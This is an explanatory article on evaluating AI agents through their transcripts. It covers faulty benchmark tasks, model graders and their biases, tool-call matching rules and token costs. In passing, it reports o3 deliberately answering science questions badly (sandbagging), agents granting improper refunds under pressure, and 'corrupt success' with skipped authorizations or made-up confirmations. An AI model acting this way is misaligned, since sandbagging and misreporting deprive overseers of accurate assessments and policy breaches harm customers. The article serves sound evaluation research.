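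The meaning of a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. If a government wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a refusal tells it nothing about the model's skill, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. A security company that wants to use the agent for its own work would count the refusal as a failure. The pass rate doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts, so a tester needs the transcripts to tell them apart.

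Kirgis and colleagues also cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on science questions. Its reasoning mentioned that doing too well would count against it. Scores alone would not distinguish these wrong answers from genuine mistakes.

Faulty software between the model and its tools can also ruin a score. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6 came last on the coding benchmark. Written reviews of its transcripts pointed to a technical fault. Its tool calls kept arriving with an extra layer of wrapping around the arguments, and the tools rejected them. Podivilov and colleagues blame OpenRouter, the service they used to access the model. The grader noted at least one such error in 20 of 21 reviews, and also noted that some calls worked once they had the right form.

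Kimi was partly at fault, though. According to 15 of the reviews, it kept sending nearly the same request after error messages had named the missing fields, and a more adaptable agent might have recovered. The score probably understates Kimi's coding ability, but nobody can tell by how much without repeating the trials through a working connection.

The largest correction concerns τ-bench's airline tasks, whose other faults the previous section described. Kirgis and colleagues studied transcripts from 13 models, looking first for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the stronger models did relatively badly. They then gave two model graders the transcripts of failed trials, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

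They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy. In eight, the instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight, the database or the grading contained an error. One answer key, for instance, had a different date of birth from the one the agent's tools returned.

Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect with pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of five trials of a task. The average for the 13 models was 20.8% on the original benchmark and 40.0% on the sound tasks alone. Because exactly half of the tasks were faulty, the original average lies midway between the figures for the sound and the faulty tasks. If x is the figure for the faulty ones, then:

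(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6

The agents almost never passed a faulty task on all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' performance by nearly 50%.

This method is partly circular, because low success rates helped identify the suspicious tasks, and dropping tasks that agents fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The case for dropping them therefore rests on the manual check. That check has some independent support, since a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of these 25. The other five remain in dispute, but they are too few to account for most of the increase.

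Faults in a test can also raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues used τ-bench's official "few-shot" harness, which puts worked examples in the agent's prompt. After spending about $1,000 on these trials, they discovered through Docent that the examples included real tasks from the test, a leak that the final scores alone would not have revealed. They threw out all the scores.

### Harm on the way

Those discarded trials contain some of the clearest examples of harm. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. GPT-5 also paid for a booking with the wrong method. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100. The agents made these mistakes even though their prompts included some of the test's own tasks. Because of that leak, the trials can't show how often agents make such mistakes under fair conditions.

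τ-bench would normally fail such trials, but with the same zero that it gives an agent for politely declining to make a booking. An airline would probably accept a good many missed bookings to avoid charging one customer twice their budget.

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to look for differences of this kind between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy didn't allow. A model grader searched for trials in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but even a twofold difference would matter to a company that expects its customers to argue.

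A tester who only reads the failures will miss any rule-breaking in trials that pass, such as trial 2 of the refund task.

### How to examine thousands of transcripts

Nobody can read transcripts that add up to the length of 6,390 novels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining code, human reading and model graders, based on practice at AISI, METR and other organisations.

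Simple code can count the turns and tokens in a transcript, list the trials that hit a time or token limit, and find places where the agent repeated the same failed call. It can also search for standard error messages such as "command not found", which may mean that the test's designers forgot to install a program. The counts are exact, but they need interpretation. An agent that passes in very few steps may have been efficient, or it may have found the answer key.

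Word searches are less dependable. In their own hacking tests, Dubois and colleagues searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" to find refusals. The searches found a few, but models refuse in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the phrases.

People then read a sample of the transcripts. A random sample gives an idea of what is typical, and Dubois and colleagues suggest adding trials that are more likely to contain a problem:

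- trials that only just passed or failed
- tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't
- trials that ended close to a limit
- successes with suspiciously few steps
- failures on easy tasks by an agent that solves harder ones.

Readers don't need to finish every transcript. For a particular incident, the five turns on either side of it may be more useful than the whole record. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until somebody has examined the details of the test and read some transcripts.

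Once people know what they are looking for, a model grader can search every transcript for it. The grader needs a rubric that defines the behaviour, preferably with examples of what does and doesn't count. Several precautions make its verdicts more reliable:

- **One dimension at a time.** Anthropic recommends a separate rubric and a separate grader for each dimension, so that one model does not have to judge honesty, tone and rule-following all at once.
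- **An "unknown" option.** If the transcript doesn't contain enough information, the grader can admit it and need not invent a verdict.
- **Pointers to evidence.** Dubois and colleagues found that graders sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. They advise testers to require an explanation before the verdict and the line numbers that support it, which also makes the verdict quick to check.
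- **Full context.** A grader that has not seen the agent's instructions cannot distinguish a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one.
- **Shorter passages.** Models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so it may help to split the transcript or remove irrelevant messages. This doesn't suit every question. An agent may refuse at first and comply later, for example, and the grader has to see both.

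The prompt should also make clear that the grader's job is to grade. When Dubois and colleagues had models grade the transcript of a hacking exercise, some graders continued the exercise.

Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing how often a behaviour appears in passing and failing trials once grading is done. If nearly all the cheating occurred in trials that failed anyway, it did not inflate the score much, although it may still matter for safety.

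### Grading the refund trials

For the refund task, the tester could give two graders one question each:

- Did the agent verify the customer's identity before it issued the refund?
- Was everything that the agent told the customer about the refund true, according to the tool results?

Each grader answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cites the relevant lines. For trial 2, the answer about identity is "no". The grader cites the policy line that requires the check and the line where the agent issued the refund without checking first. (Code could also find this omission, since verification is a tool call.) The answer about honesty is "yes", because the agent correctly told the customer that the refund had gone through.

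| Trial | Refund recorded | Identity verified first | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five trials pass on outcome, but only three meet all three requirements, so the pass rate falls from 80% to 60% if the shop makes them all compulsory. The separate columns are more useful to a developer than either percentage because they show what to fix. The developer would need to add a safeguard that blocks refunds to unverified customers after trial 2, and make the agent check that a refund went through before announcing it after trial 3.

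### Can a model be trusted to grade transcripts?

A language model used to grade transcripts may be unreliable in the same way as the agents it grades. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, and researchers have begun to test it.

AgentLens is a useful case because its designers checked their graders for bias. Podivilov and colleagues built it to evaluate coding agents, including one developed by their company, Explyt. They based its 16 scenarios on interviews with programmers about their recent work and on anonymised records of real use. A language model plays the user. Each agent goes through every scenario twice, once with a relaxed user who offers little help and once with a frustrated user who can be rude, which produces 32 transcripts.

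Code checks the results where possible, for instance by running tests. Model graders then score each transcript on five dimensions: the end result, how well the agent followed instructions, avoidable mistakes such as loops and skipped checks, how pleasant the agent was to work with, and how it used tools. Every score comes with a written review that cites passages from the transcript.

AgentLens can also show a grader two transcripts from the same scenario and ask which agent did better. In such comparisons, a model may favour an agent because of its position on the page. To test for this, Podivilov and colleagues ran the comparisons in both orders. Let s(A,B) be the advantage that the grader gives to the second agent when A comes first and B second. If order makes no difference, s(B,A) is the same number with the opposite sign. The two scores can then be split into two parts:

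effect = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

residual = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

The effect is the difference between the agents that remains when their order is swapped, and the residual is the part that depends on the order. Order hardly mattered when Claude Opus 4.7 was compared with the much weaker Haiku 4.5. The effects ranged in size from 0.37 to 0.51 across the five dimensions, and no residual was larger than 0.03.

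Podivilov and colleagues also compared two sets of transcripts from the same model, GLM-5.1. The residuals were again small, at 0.04 or less, but the effect on the end result was 0.20, and the grader preferred the same set in both orders. Perhaps the agent had better luck in that set. Whatever the cause, a gap of 0.20 between two different agents would be weak evidence that one is better. The test covered only these two pairs, and it used averages, so order effects that favoured different agents on different tasks could have cancelled out.

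Graders may also prefer the work of their own model family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same 157 comparisons of transcripts from the two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of them. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge favoured the agent from its own family, and in 5% each favoured the other's.

In 29 disagreements each judge favoured its own family, and in 7 each favoured the other's. Without a family preference, the split should have been about even. The surplus of 22 comparisons, or 14% of the total, is a rough measure of the bias. Half of it came from pleasantness, the most subjective of the five dimensions, where all 11 disagreements favoured the judge's own family. A model may well rate its own style highly. The test can't show whether one judge was more biased than the other.

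Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 on average, so the bias affected close calls but not the overall winner. Podivilov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the only grader for their published scores. Every agent therefore had the same grader, but this choice may give OpenAI's models a small advantage. A tester who compares models from two companies could use a grader from a third.

### Do model graders agree with people?

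A grader without these biases can still be wrong, so the more important comparison is with human judgment. Podivilov and colleagues made a small, informal comparison. Their impression was that the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they don't present this as a firm result. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured agreement on agent transcripts more carefully.

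Most of them report Cohen's kappa (κ), because the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two graders each pass 90% of trials at random. They will agree 82% of the time by pure chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two graders in the example agreed on 90% of trials, κ would be only 0.44.

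A model's verdicts often agree closely with human ones when the rubric consists of specific requirements. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, a model and human labellers graded the same 100 transcripts and agreed on 95.7% of the criteria (κ = 0.89). Only one person labelled each transcript, so the study can't show how well people would have agreed with each other. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, used 128 transcripts and four annotators, and κ was at least 0.64 for each annotator. The model and the annotators disagreed over single criteria 148 times, and the model was more lenient in 79 of these cases and stricter in 69.

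In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people reviewed 117 transcripts. On the development transcripts, agreement measured by κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 depending on the dimension. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was only slightly lower on the separate test set (0.74) than on the development transcripts (0.77).

Human labels are imperfect too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 transcripts as successes or failures, with two to four students on each. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. A model that matched one student much more often than that might only be reproducing that student's quirks. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators looked for deception in 48 logs of agents playing a social game. Agreement was κ = 0.79 between people and slightly lower, κ = 0.71, between people and the model.

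Models do less well at judging the quality of the process. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Model graders agreed well with people about the final explanations, with κ of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures. But κ was only 0.48 on whether the agent had a sound plan for validating its explanation. People also agreed less with each other about this, so the question itself may partly explain the lower agreement.

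The weakest results come from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), in which a model labelled single steps as planning, reasoning, retrieval and so on. κ ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across the four kinds of behaviour with reported figures. The study used only eight transcripts, one human annotator and one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, so a better grader might do much better. But single steps are likely to be hard to grade in general. As *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, whether a step makes sense can depend on what happened many steps earlier, and a computer-use transcript may have hundreds of steps.

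These studies used different graders and tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable. They suggest that a model grades more reliably on a narrow question with visible evidence, such as "Did the agent verify the customer's identity before the refund?", than on a broad one, such as "Did the agent plan its work well?" Dubois and colleagues found something similar with refusals, which are fairly easy to define. Their grader sorted transcripts into four categories and matched a researcher's labels 99.0% of the time.

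### False alarms and missed cases

When a grader is used to find problems, a single agreement figure combines false alarms with missed cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged transcripts on three benchmarks and found precision between 0.87 and 1.00. They did not measure recall, because that would have meant reading long transcripts the grader had not flagged, so their counts of bad behaviour could be too low.

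Kirgis and colleagues could measure both, because they had checked all 50 airline tasks by hand:

| Who flagged the faulty tasks | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | κ with the manual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The κ values follow from the published counts. Both models found nearly all of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks along with 23 faulty ones. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual check almost as well as the second human team did, which reflects the difficulty of the question as much as the model's ability.

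False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of a shop's 1,000 transcripts contain a payment to the wrong person, and a grader catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It will flag 19 real cases and 49 harmless ones, so only 28% of its flags will be correct. The grader is still useful, since a person can read 68 transcripts far more easily than 1,000. But if the shop reported that 6.8% of its transcripts contained a payment to the wrong person, it would more than triple the true figure of 2%.

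A tester should therefore check each grader against people before relying on its numbers. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a good design, in which three experts independently labelled 100 transcripts without seeing the grader model's verdicts. The experts had the same instructions and data as the model, so any disagreement came from judgment rather than from different information. The sample should include transcripts that the grader did not flag, because it may have missed problems in them. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the check after switching grader models, because two models may apply the same rubric differently.

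## How should tool calls be graded?

A tool call consists of a function's name and its arguments, the values that go into the function. A tester can ask seven questions about a call, roughly in this order:

| Question | How to check it | A failure in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | Code parses it and compares it with the tool's published format | The amount is the text "$80", but the tool accepts only a number |
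| Is it the right tool? | Code compares the function's name with the acceptable ones | The agent issues store credit |
| Are the arguments right? | Code compares each value with the expected value or range | The agent refunds $800 |
| Was the call needed? | The tester writes tasks that need no call, or a model grader decides | The agent fetches every order the customer ever placed |
| Did it come in a required order? | Code compares the positions of two calls | The agent pays first and verifies the customer afterwards |
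| Did it succeed? | Code reads the result that the tool returned | The payment service rejects the refund |
| Did the agent recover from an error? | Code or a model grader looks at the calls after the error | The agent sends the same faulty call again |

The five refund trials made these calls:

- Trial 1 (six calls): fetch the customer's account, verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy, issue the refund, send the confirmation.
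- Trial 2 (four calls): look up the order, read the policy, issue the refund, send the confirmation.
- Trial 3 (nine calls): the first four calls of trial 1, then three refund attempts that all fail, a second look at the order, and the confirmation.
- Trial 4 (seven calls): the same as trial 1, except that the first refund attempt fails and the second succeeds.
- Trial 5 (six calls): the same as trial 1, except that the agent reads the policy first.

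The refund calls in trials 3 and 4 failed because the agent wrote the amount as "$80". In trial 4 it read the error message and sent the number 80 instead, but in trial 3 it sent the same call three times.

### Matching a single call

Comparing calls as plain text would reject harmless differences. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, avoid this by comparing syntax trees. A parser breaks each call into its parts, with the function's name at the top and the parameters and their values below. These two calls differ as text:

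`process_refund(order="A17", amount=80)`

`process_refund(amount=80, order="A17")`

Both calls contain the same function, parameters and values, so they match the same answer. The evaluation harness doesn't have to run the call, so the method can scale to thousands of functions.

The benchmark's current version, V4, adds web search, memory and format sensitivity, according to Berkeley's package page. *UniACE* (2026) restates V4's rules for single calls as instructions to a model grader. The function's name must match strictly, then the arguments must match, and any extra parameter counts as invented.

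The leaderboard's error script sorts failed calls into categories. *Live API-Bench* (2025) lists them in the order they are checked: output that code can't parse, the wrong number of calls, the wrong format, a function that doesn't exist, the wrong choice among existing functions, a missing parameter, an unexpected parameter, and a wrong value or type. The script puts each example in the first category that fits and checks no further, so a low count of argument errors may only mean that few answers reached the argument check.

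Figures from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) show the effect. The paper compares models trained on different collections of example calls, using BFCL tasks that need several functions. The model trained on a collection called ToolACE had a wrong name or value in 7% of examples, against 10% for the model trained on the paper's own data. But 38% of the ToolACE model's answers had already failed because code couldn't parse them or they had the wrong number of calls, against 10% for the other model. Among the answers that reached the last check, the error rates were about the same:

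7 / 62 ≈ 11%

10 / 90 ≈ 11%

The tester also has to decide how exact an argument must be. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, the refund call passes with any amount up to $100. This is a sensible test of a spending limit, but it would pass a $95 refund on an $80 order. The refund amount needs an exact check, while a search query needs a looser one because many wordings would find the same page.

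### Matching a sequence of calls

To grade a whole sequence, a tester can write down one set of calls that completes the task, such as those of trial 1, and compare other trials with it. The verdict depends on the matching rule:

- **Exact sequence.** The trial must contain the same calls in the same order and nothing else.
- **In order, extras allowed.** The reference calls must appear in the same order, but other calls may come between them.
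- **Any order, extras allowed.** The reference calls must all appear somewhere.
- **Required and forbidden calls only.** The tester drops the reference sequence and writes down the obligations. For the refund, a successful identity check must come before any payment, exactly one refund must succeed, and a confirmation must follow it.

Trial 5 fails under the first two rules and passes under the others, although the only difference is when the agent read the policy. The table also includes two other trials and an imaginary agent that makes the same six calls as trial 1 but pays before it verifies the customer.

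| Rule | Trial 5 (policy read first) | Trial 4 (one failed call) | Trial 2 (no verification) | Pays, then verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In order, extras allowed | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Any order, extras allowed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Required and forbidden calls only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Only the last rule gives the verdicts the shop would want in all four cases. The grader also has to ignore failed calls before it compares anything. If it looks only at function names, trial 3 wrongly passes under the second and third rules, because the refund function appears three times between the policy and the confirmation.

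*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores several of these side by side. It has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools. Some tasks need independent calls, so their reference is an unordered set. Others need a chain in which each call uses the output of an earlier one. "Exact match" measures whether the agent chose exactly the reference tools, "inclusion" is the share of the reference tools it chose, and "usage" checks the arguments.

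An agent's score depends heavily on the measure. On indirectly worded requests with independent calls, Claude 3.7 included 55.4% of the right tools on average but chose exactly the right set only 13.5% of the time. Claude 3.7 is an old model, but any agent that gets most of a set right will show a similar gap.

The same results suggest that exact matching rejects some good work. GPT-5 mini gave the right final answer to 38.0% of these requests, as judged by a model grader, but its tools matched exactly in only 15.5%. So in at least 22.5% of requests, it reached the right answer with a different set of tools. Some of those answers may have come from a valid alternative or a harmless extra call. Others may have come from the model's own knowledge, which He and colleagues mention as a way to answer correctly despite wrong calls.

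In the original test, a model mainly has to predict all the calls at once. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) adapts it for agents that work step by step. The agent has to search for its tools, and if it makes a wrong call, it gets a general failure message and can try again. This tests recovery as well as prediction. But calling a tool outside the reference set also returns a failure, so the agent can't finish the task with other tools, even if they offer a good solution.

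A tester can allow for different routes by listing all the valid ones. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, do this by working out which tools depend on which. Their example is a slide presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create the file (0), find the film ranking (1), get details of the film (2) and make the slides (3). Step 2 needs the result of step 1, and step 3 needs the results of steps 0 and 2. With square brackets for calls made at the same time, there are five valid paths:

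- 0, 1, 2, 3
- 1, 0, 2, 3
- 1, 2, 0, 3
- [0, 1], 2, 3
- 1, [0, 2], 3

The grader follows the agent's calls and removes paths that no longer match them. If the agent starts with step 1, three paths remain. If it then does step 0 alone, only the second path is left. Completing that path counts as a success, but it takes four rounds of calls when three would have been enough. The success rate is the share of trials that complete any valid path, and the optimal-path rate is the share that complete one of the shortest. This method accepts any sensible order, but a single call outside the tree ends the match, even if the call did no harm.

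An agent can improve more on one kind of progress than on the other. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, gave an agent a memory of lessons from earlier attempts at the benchmark's tasks. Its score for progress through the task rose from 29.3 to 50.4, while its optimal-path rate, which measures how often it finished by the shortest path, rose only from 29.1 to 39.8.

For longer conversations, BFCL checks what the agent's calls do and return instead of matching their sequence. *Switchcraft* (2026) explains that the evaluation harness runs up to 21 of the agent's calls for each turn and makes two checks. The environment must end in the same state as it does after the reference calls, and the agent's results must include every result that the reference calls returned. Extra calls are allowed, but one that changes the state can make the agent fail a turn it had already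 solved.

This is more lenient than requiring an exact sequence, but it can still fail an agent that took a valid route. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that an agent can fail because it wrote a value in another notation or finished some work one turn earlier than scripted. The second check can also fail an agent that skipped a look-up because it didn't need the information.

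### Should the path count at all?

Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls was too brittle, and it usually advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) provides some support for this advice. Three experts reviewed 496 trials from four tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL V4 and τ²-bench, and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 (18.5%). One cause was "trajectory lock-in", where the grader accepts only one way of doing the task. The 18.5% also includes disagreements caused by wrong answer keys, unreliable model graders and failed work that was marked as passing, so it doesn't show how common lock-in is. The paper also introduces a rival benchmark, which gave the team a reason to look hard for faults in existing ones.

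Other researchers object that some steps are mandatory. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a completed task in which the agent skipped an authorization, made up a confirmation or told the customer the wrong policy.

Such cases may be common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 transcripts in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. The model is old, and the count treats all rules alike. Working something out without the prescribed tool and changing an order without the customer's confirmation both count as violations, but a shop would worry much more about the second. The 83% is therefore better evidence that the outcome score misses procedural violations than that the agent did much harm.

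The refund task suggests that both sides are right about different steps. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer before paying, so a grader should fail trial 2. No policy specifies whether the agent should read the rules before or after it looks up the order, so a grader that fails trial 5 is wrong. A grader should check a step in a reference sequence if an employee would get in trouble for skipping it.

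Anthropic's own example is consistent with this. It requires calls to verify the customer, process the refund and send the confirmation, but doesn't require any of the look-ups. However, it doesn't specify the order of the calls, so the imaginary agent that pays first would pass unless the tester also required verification before payment.

For larger tasks, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a graph of the necessary steps ("milestones"), the pairs of steps that must come in a certain order, and the dangerous actions the agent must never take ("minefields"). The agent can decide everything else. A language model drafts several plans for the task, and a milestone stays in the graph if it appears in most of the valid ones. This saves a lot of work, but it may mistake a usual step for a necessary one. For instance, most plans for a refund would include reading the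 policy, but an agent that already had the policy in its instructions wouldn't need to read it. A person should still check the graph against the actual rules.

### Calls that should not be made

An agent can also make a correct call that it had no reason to make. A test set in which every task needs a tool can't reveal this, because an agent that always uses the tool gets full marks.

Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its Claude chatbot. The developers wanted Claude to search when it needed current information, such as the weather, and to answer questions like who founded Apple from memory. They wrote tests for both cases and revised the prompts and tests many times before finding a good balance. If half the questions need a search, an agent that always searches scores 50%, and so does one that never searches.

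BFCL has similar tests, in which the agent has a tool that looks relevant but isn't. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity*, a model asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas called a function that searches for lawsuits. The three models compared there each made between 6 and 17 needless calls in 240 examples (2.5% to 7.1%). *PluginEval* (2026) distinguishes tests where the agent must avoid a particular tool from tests where it must call no tools. For agents that operate a computer, *ToolCUA* (2026) reports a tool-use rate from OSWorld-MCP, an extension of OSWorld. That benchmark separates tasks where a tool helps from tasks where it doesn't, so an agent can't improve its rate just by calling more tools.

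The more serious case is an agent that acts when it should ask. If the customer has two orders for $80 and doesn't say which one to refund, the agent should ask. BFCL's multi-turn section has 800 tasks, and half of them contain a turn where a value or a function is missing and the agent is supposed to ask for it or explain the problem. Liu and Han found that the benchmark never scores that turn. The reference has no calls there, so the grader skips it whether the agent asked or guessed. The simulated user also can't answer questions. An agent that asks again on a later turn, where the reference does contain a call, fails the whole task.

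Liu and Han built a fairer test from the same material. Each of these tasks has a twin in which the missing information is present. In 223 such pairs, the information determines whether the agent should change something, such as placing an order. They recorded whether the agent attempted a change on that turn and took the average of two rates:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which it acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

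An agent that always acts gets 50% for decision accuracy, and so does one that never acts. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for a decision accuracy of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. On the official score for the same tasks, it came sixth with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B came first with 58.7%, but it held back on only 56.5% of the incomplete requests. GPT-5.4's lead in decision accuracy is small, and its margin of error overlaps with those of the next five models. Its change in rank is therefore less informative than the fact that the official score doesn't measure the decision to act or hold back.

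In a second experiment, Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt, telling it to act without asking. On the tasks with a missing value, it attempted a change on 22.8% of the incomplete requests, up from 11.4%. Its official score on those tasks rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but its decision accuracy did not clearly change. When they told Gemma 4 31B to ask first, its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories. Tuning an agent to the official score would therefore train it to guess missing values instead of asking for them.

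### Failed calls and recoveries

Four of the 32 calls in the refund trials failed, or 12.5%, so the call success rate is 87.5%. *ASTRA* (2026), a method for training agents, calculates the rate for each trial separately:

call success = successful calls / all calls

Trial 3 scores 6/9, or 67%, trial 4 scores 6/7, or 86%, and the other three score 100%. The average of the five scores is 90.5%, a little higher than 87.5%, because trial 3, which is long and has the most failures, counts no more than a short trial. Either figure is reasonable as long as the tester says which it is.

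Neither figure measures whether the agent followed procedure. In trial 2, the agent broke the shop's most important rule by leaving out a required call, but its call success rate was perfect because the rate counts only the calls it made. In trial 4, a call failed, but the agent did nothing wrong that the customer would notice. *ASTRA* also scores conciseness, the share of calls that were necessary and not redundant, but this wouldn't reveal the problem in trial 2 either, because all four calls the agent made were useful. The tester needs a success rate to find out whether the tools work, and a list of required calls to find out whether the agent followed the rules.

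An agent's response to a failed call should get its own score. The benchmark proposed by Vaghasiya and colleagues lets an agent read the error and retry within limits, and it records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair. It would count the refund as repaired in trial 4 and as never completed in trial 3. BFCL's multi-turn score has no category for repaired calls, and a mistake in one turn fails the task even if the agent corrects it in the next.

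### Finding a fault from tool data

Success rates for each tool can show where a fault lies. If one kind of error affects every tool, the cause is probably in the connection between the model and its tools. If it affects only one tool, the tester should look at that tool and at how the model uses it.

Kimi K2.6's last place in AgentLens, the coding benchmark from the previous section, fits the first pattern. The extra wrapping around its arguments appeared in calls to read files, search text, run commands and make edits, which supports the view that the provider was largely to blame. A model that is weak at programming might choose bad edits, but it is unlikely to fail in the same way when reading a file. In 11 of the 21 reviews, the errors blocked the work altogether, for example by preventing the agent from ever making an edit or running a test. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in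 which one model's BFCL V4 score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when a researcher changed only the software that served the model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the second pattern. Its file-editing calls succeeded 93% of the time in Claude Code but only 66% in Explyt's harness. Podivilov and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have become familiar with Claude Code during training. Claude Opus 4.7's edits succeeded 100% of the time in Explyt's harness and 92% in Claude Code, so the tool itself worked. A developer who saw only Haiku's overall result might have replaced the model, when a clearer description of the editing tool might have been enough.

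Haiku's problem barely showed in the model grader's overall score for tool use, which was 53 out of 100 in Explyt's harness and 55 in Claude Code. A simple count for each tool was therefore more informative here than one score covering all of them.

Better tool use also didn't guarantee better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 for tool use in Explyt's harness and 58 in Claude Code, but it passed the formal checks in 26 of 32 trials in Explyt's harness and 29 in Claude Code. The three-trial difference could be luck, but there is no sign that better tool use led to more finished work. Opus passed 26 trials in both harnesses, despite the failed edits in Claude Code. It presumably repaired most of them, as the shop's agent did in trial 4.

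## How is cost measured, and how does it change a comparison?

The five refund trials cost between $0.05 and $0.14 each. Most of that money goes to the company that provides the model, which charges by the token and has different prices for different kinds of token. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, give a formula that keeps these kinds apart. With a term added for machines, the cost of a trial is:

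cost = (U × p_U) + (R × p_R) + (W × p_W) + (O × p_O) + tool charges + machine charges

Each p is the price of one token of that kind, and the quantities are:

- U is uncached input, the text that the provider has to process from scratch at the full input price.
- R is cache reads. Providers keep input they have already processed in a prompt cache, and charge less, often a tenth of the full price, when a later request begins with the same text.
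- W is cache writes, the input that the provider stores for later. Anthropic charges extra for this, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has no such charge.
- O is output, which includes the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as its messages. A token of output typically costs about five times as much as a token of uncached input.

Tool charges are fees for services such as web searches, and machine charges are the rent for the computers the agent uses. In Weinberger and Hozez's tests, all the tools ran locally for free, but having the model read their results accounted for 4–12% of the cost of a trial. A tester should leave out costs that exist only because of the test, such as the cost of running the model that plays the customer and the models that grade the agent.

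### Why input dominates the bill

The harness sends the model the whole history again at every step. Suppose that a trial starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and that each step adds 2,000 tokens. The first step sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fortieth 88,000. Over 40 steps, the total is:

40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 1,960,000

Only 88,000 of these tokens are new. The other 95.5% repeat something the provider has already processed, so a cache can make a big difference. At illustrative prices of $3 per million uncached tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, and ignoring any charge for cache writes, the input costs:

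- no cache: 1.96 × $3 = $5.88
- 95% cached: (1.862 × $0.30) + (0.098 × $3) ≈ $0.85

Output adds much less to the bill. If the model wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, it would write 20,000 in all, which would cost $0.30 at $15 per million. That is about 5% of the total without a cache and 26% with one.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) breaks down the actual cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness on coding tasks. Cache reads made up 58% of the cost, cache writes 17% and output 25%, with almost no uncached input.

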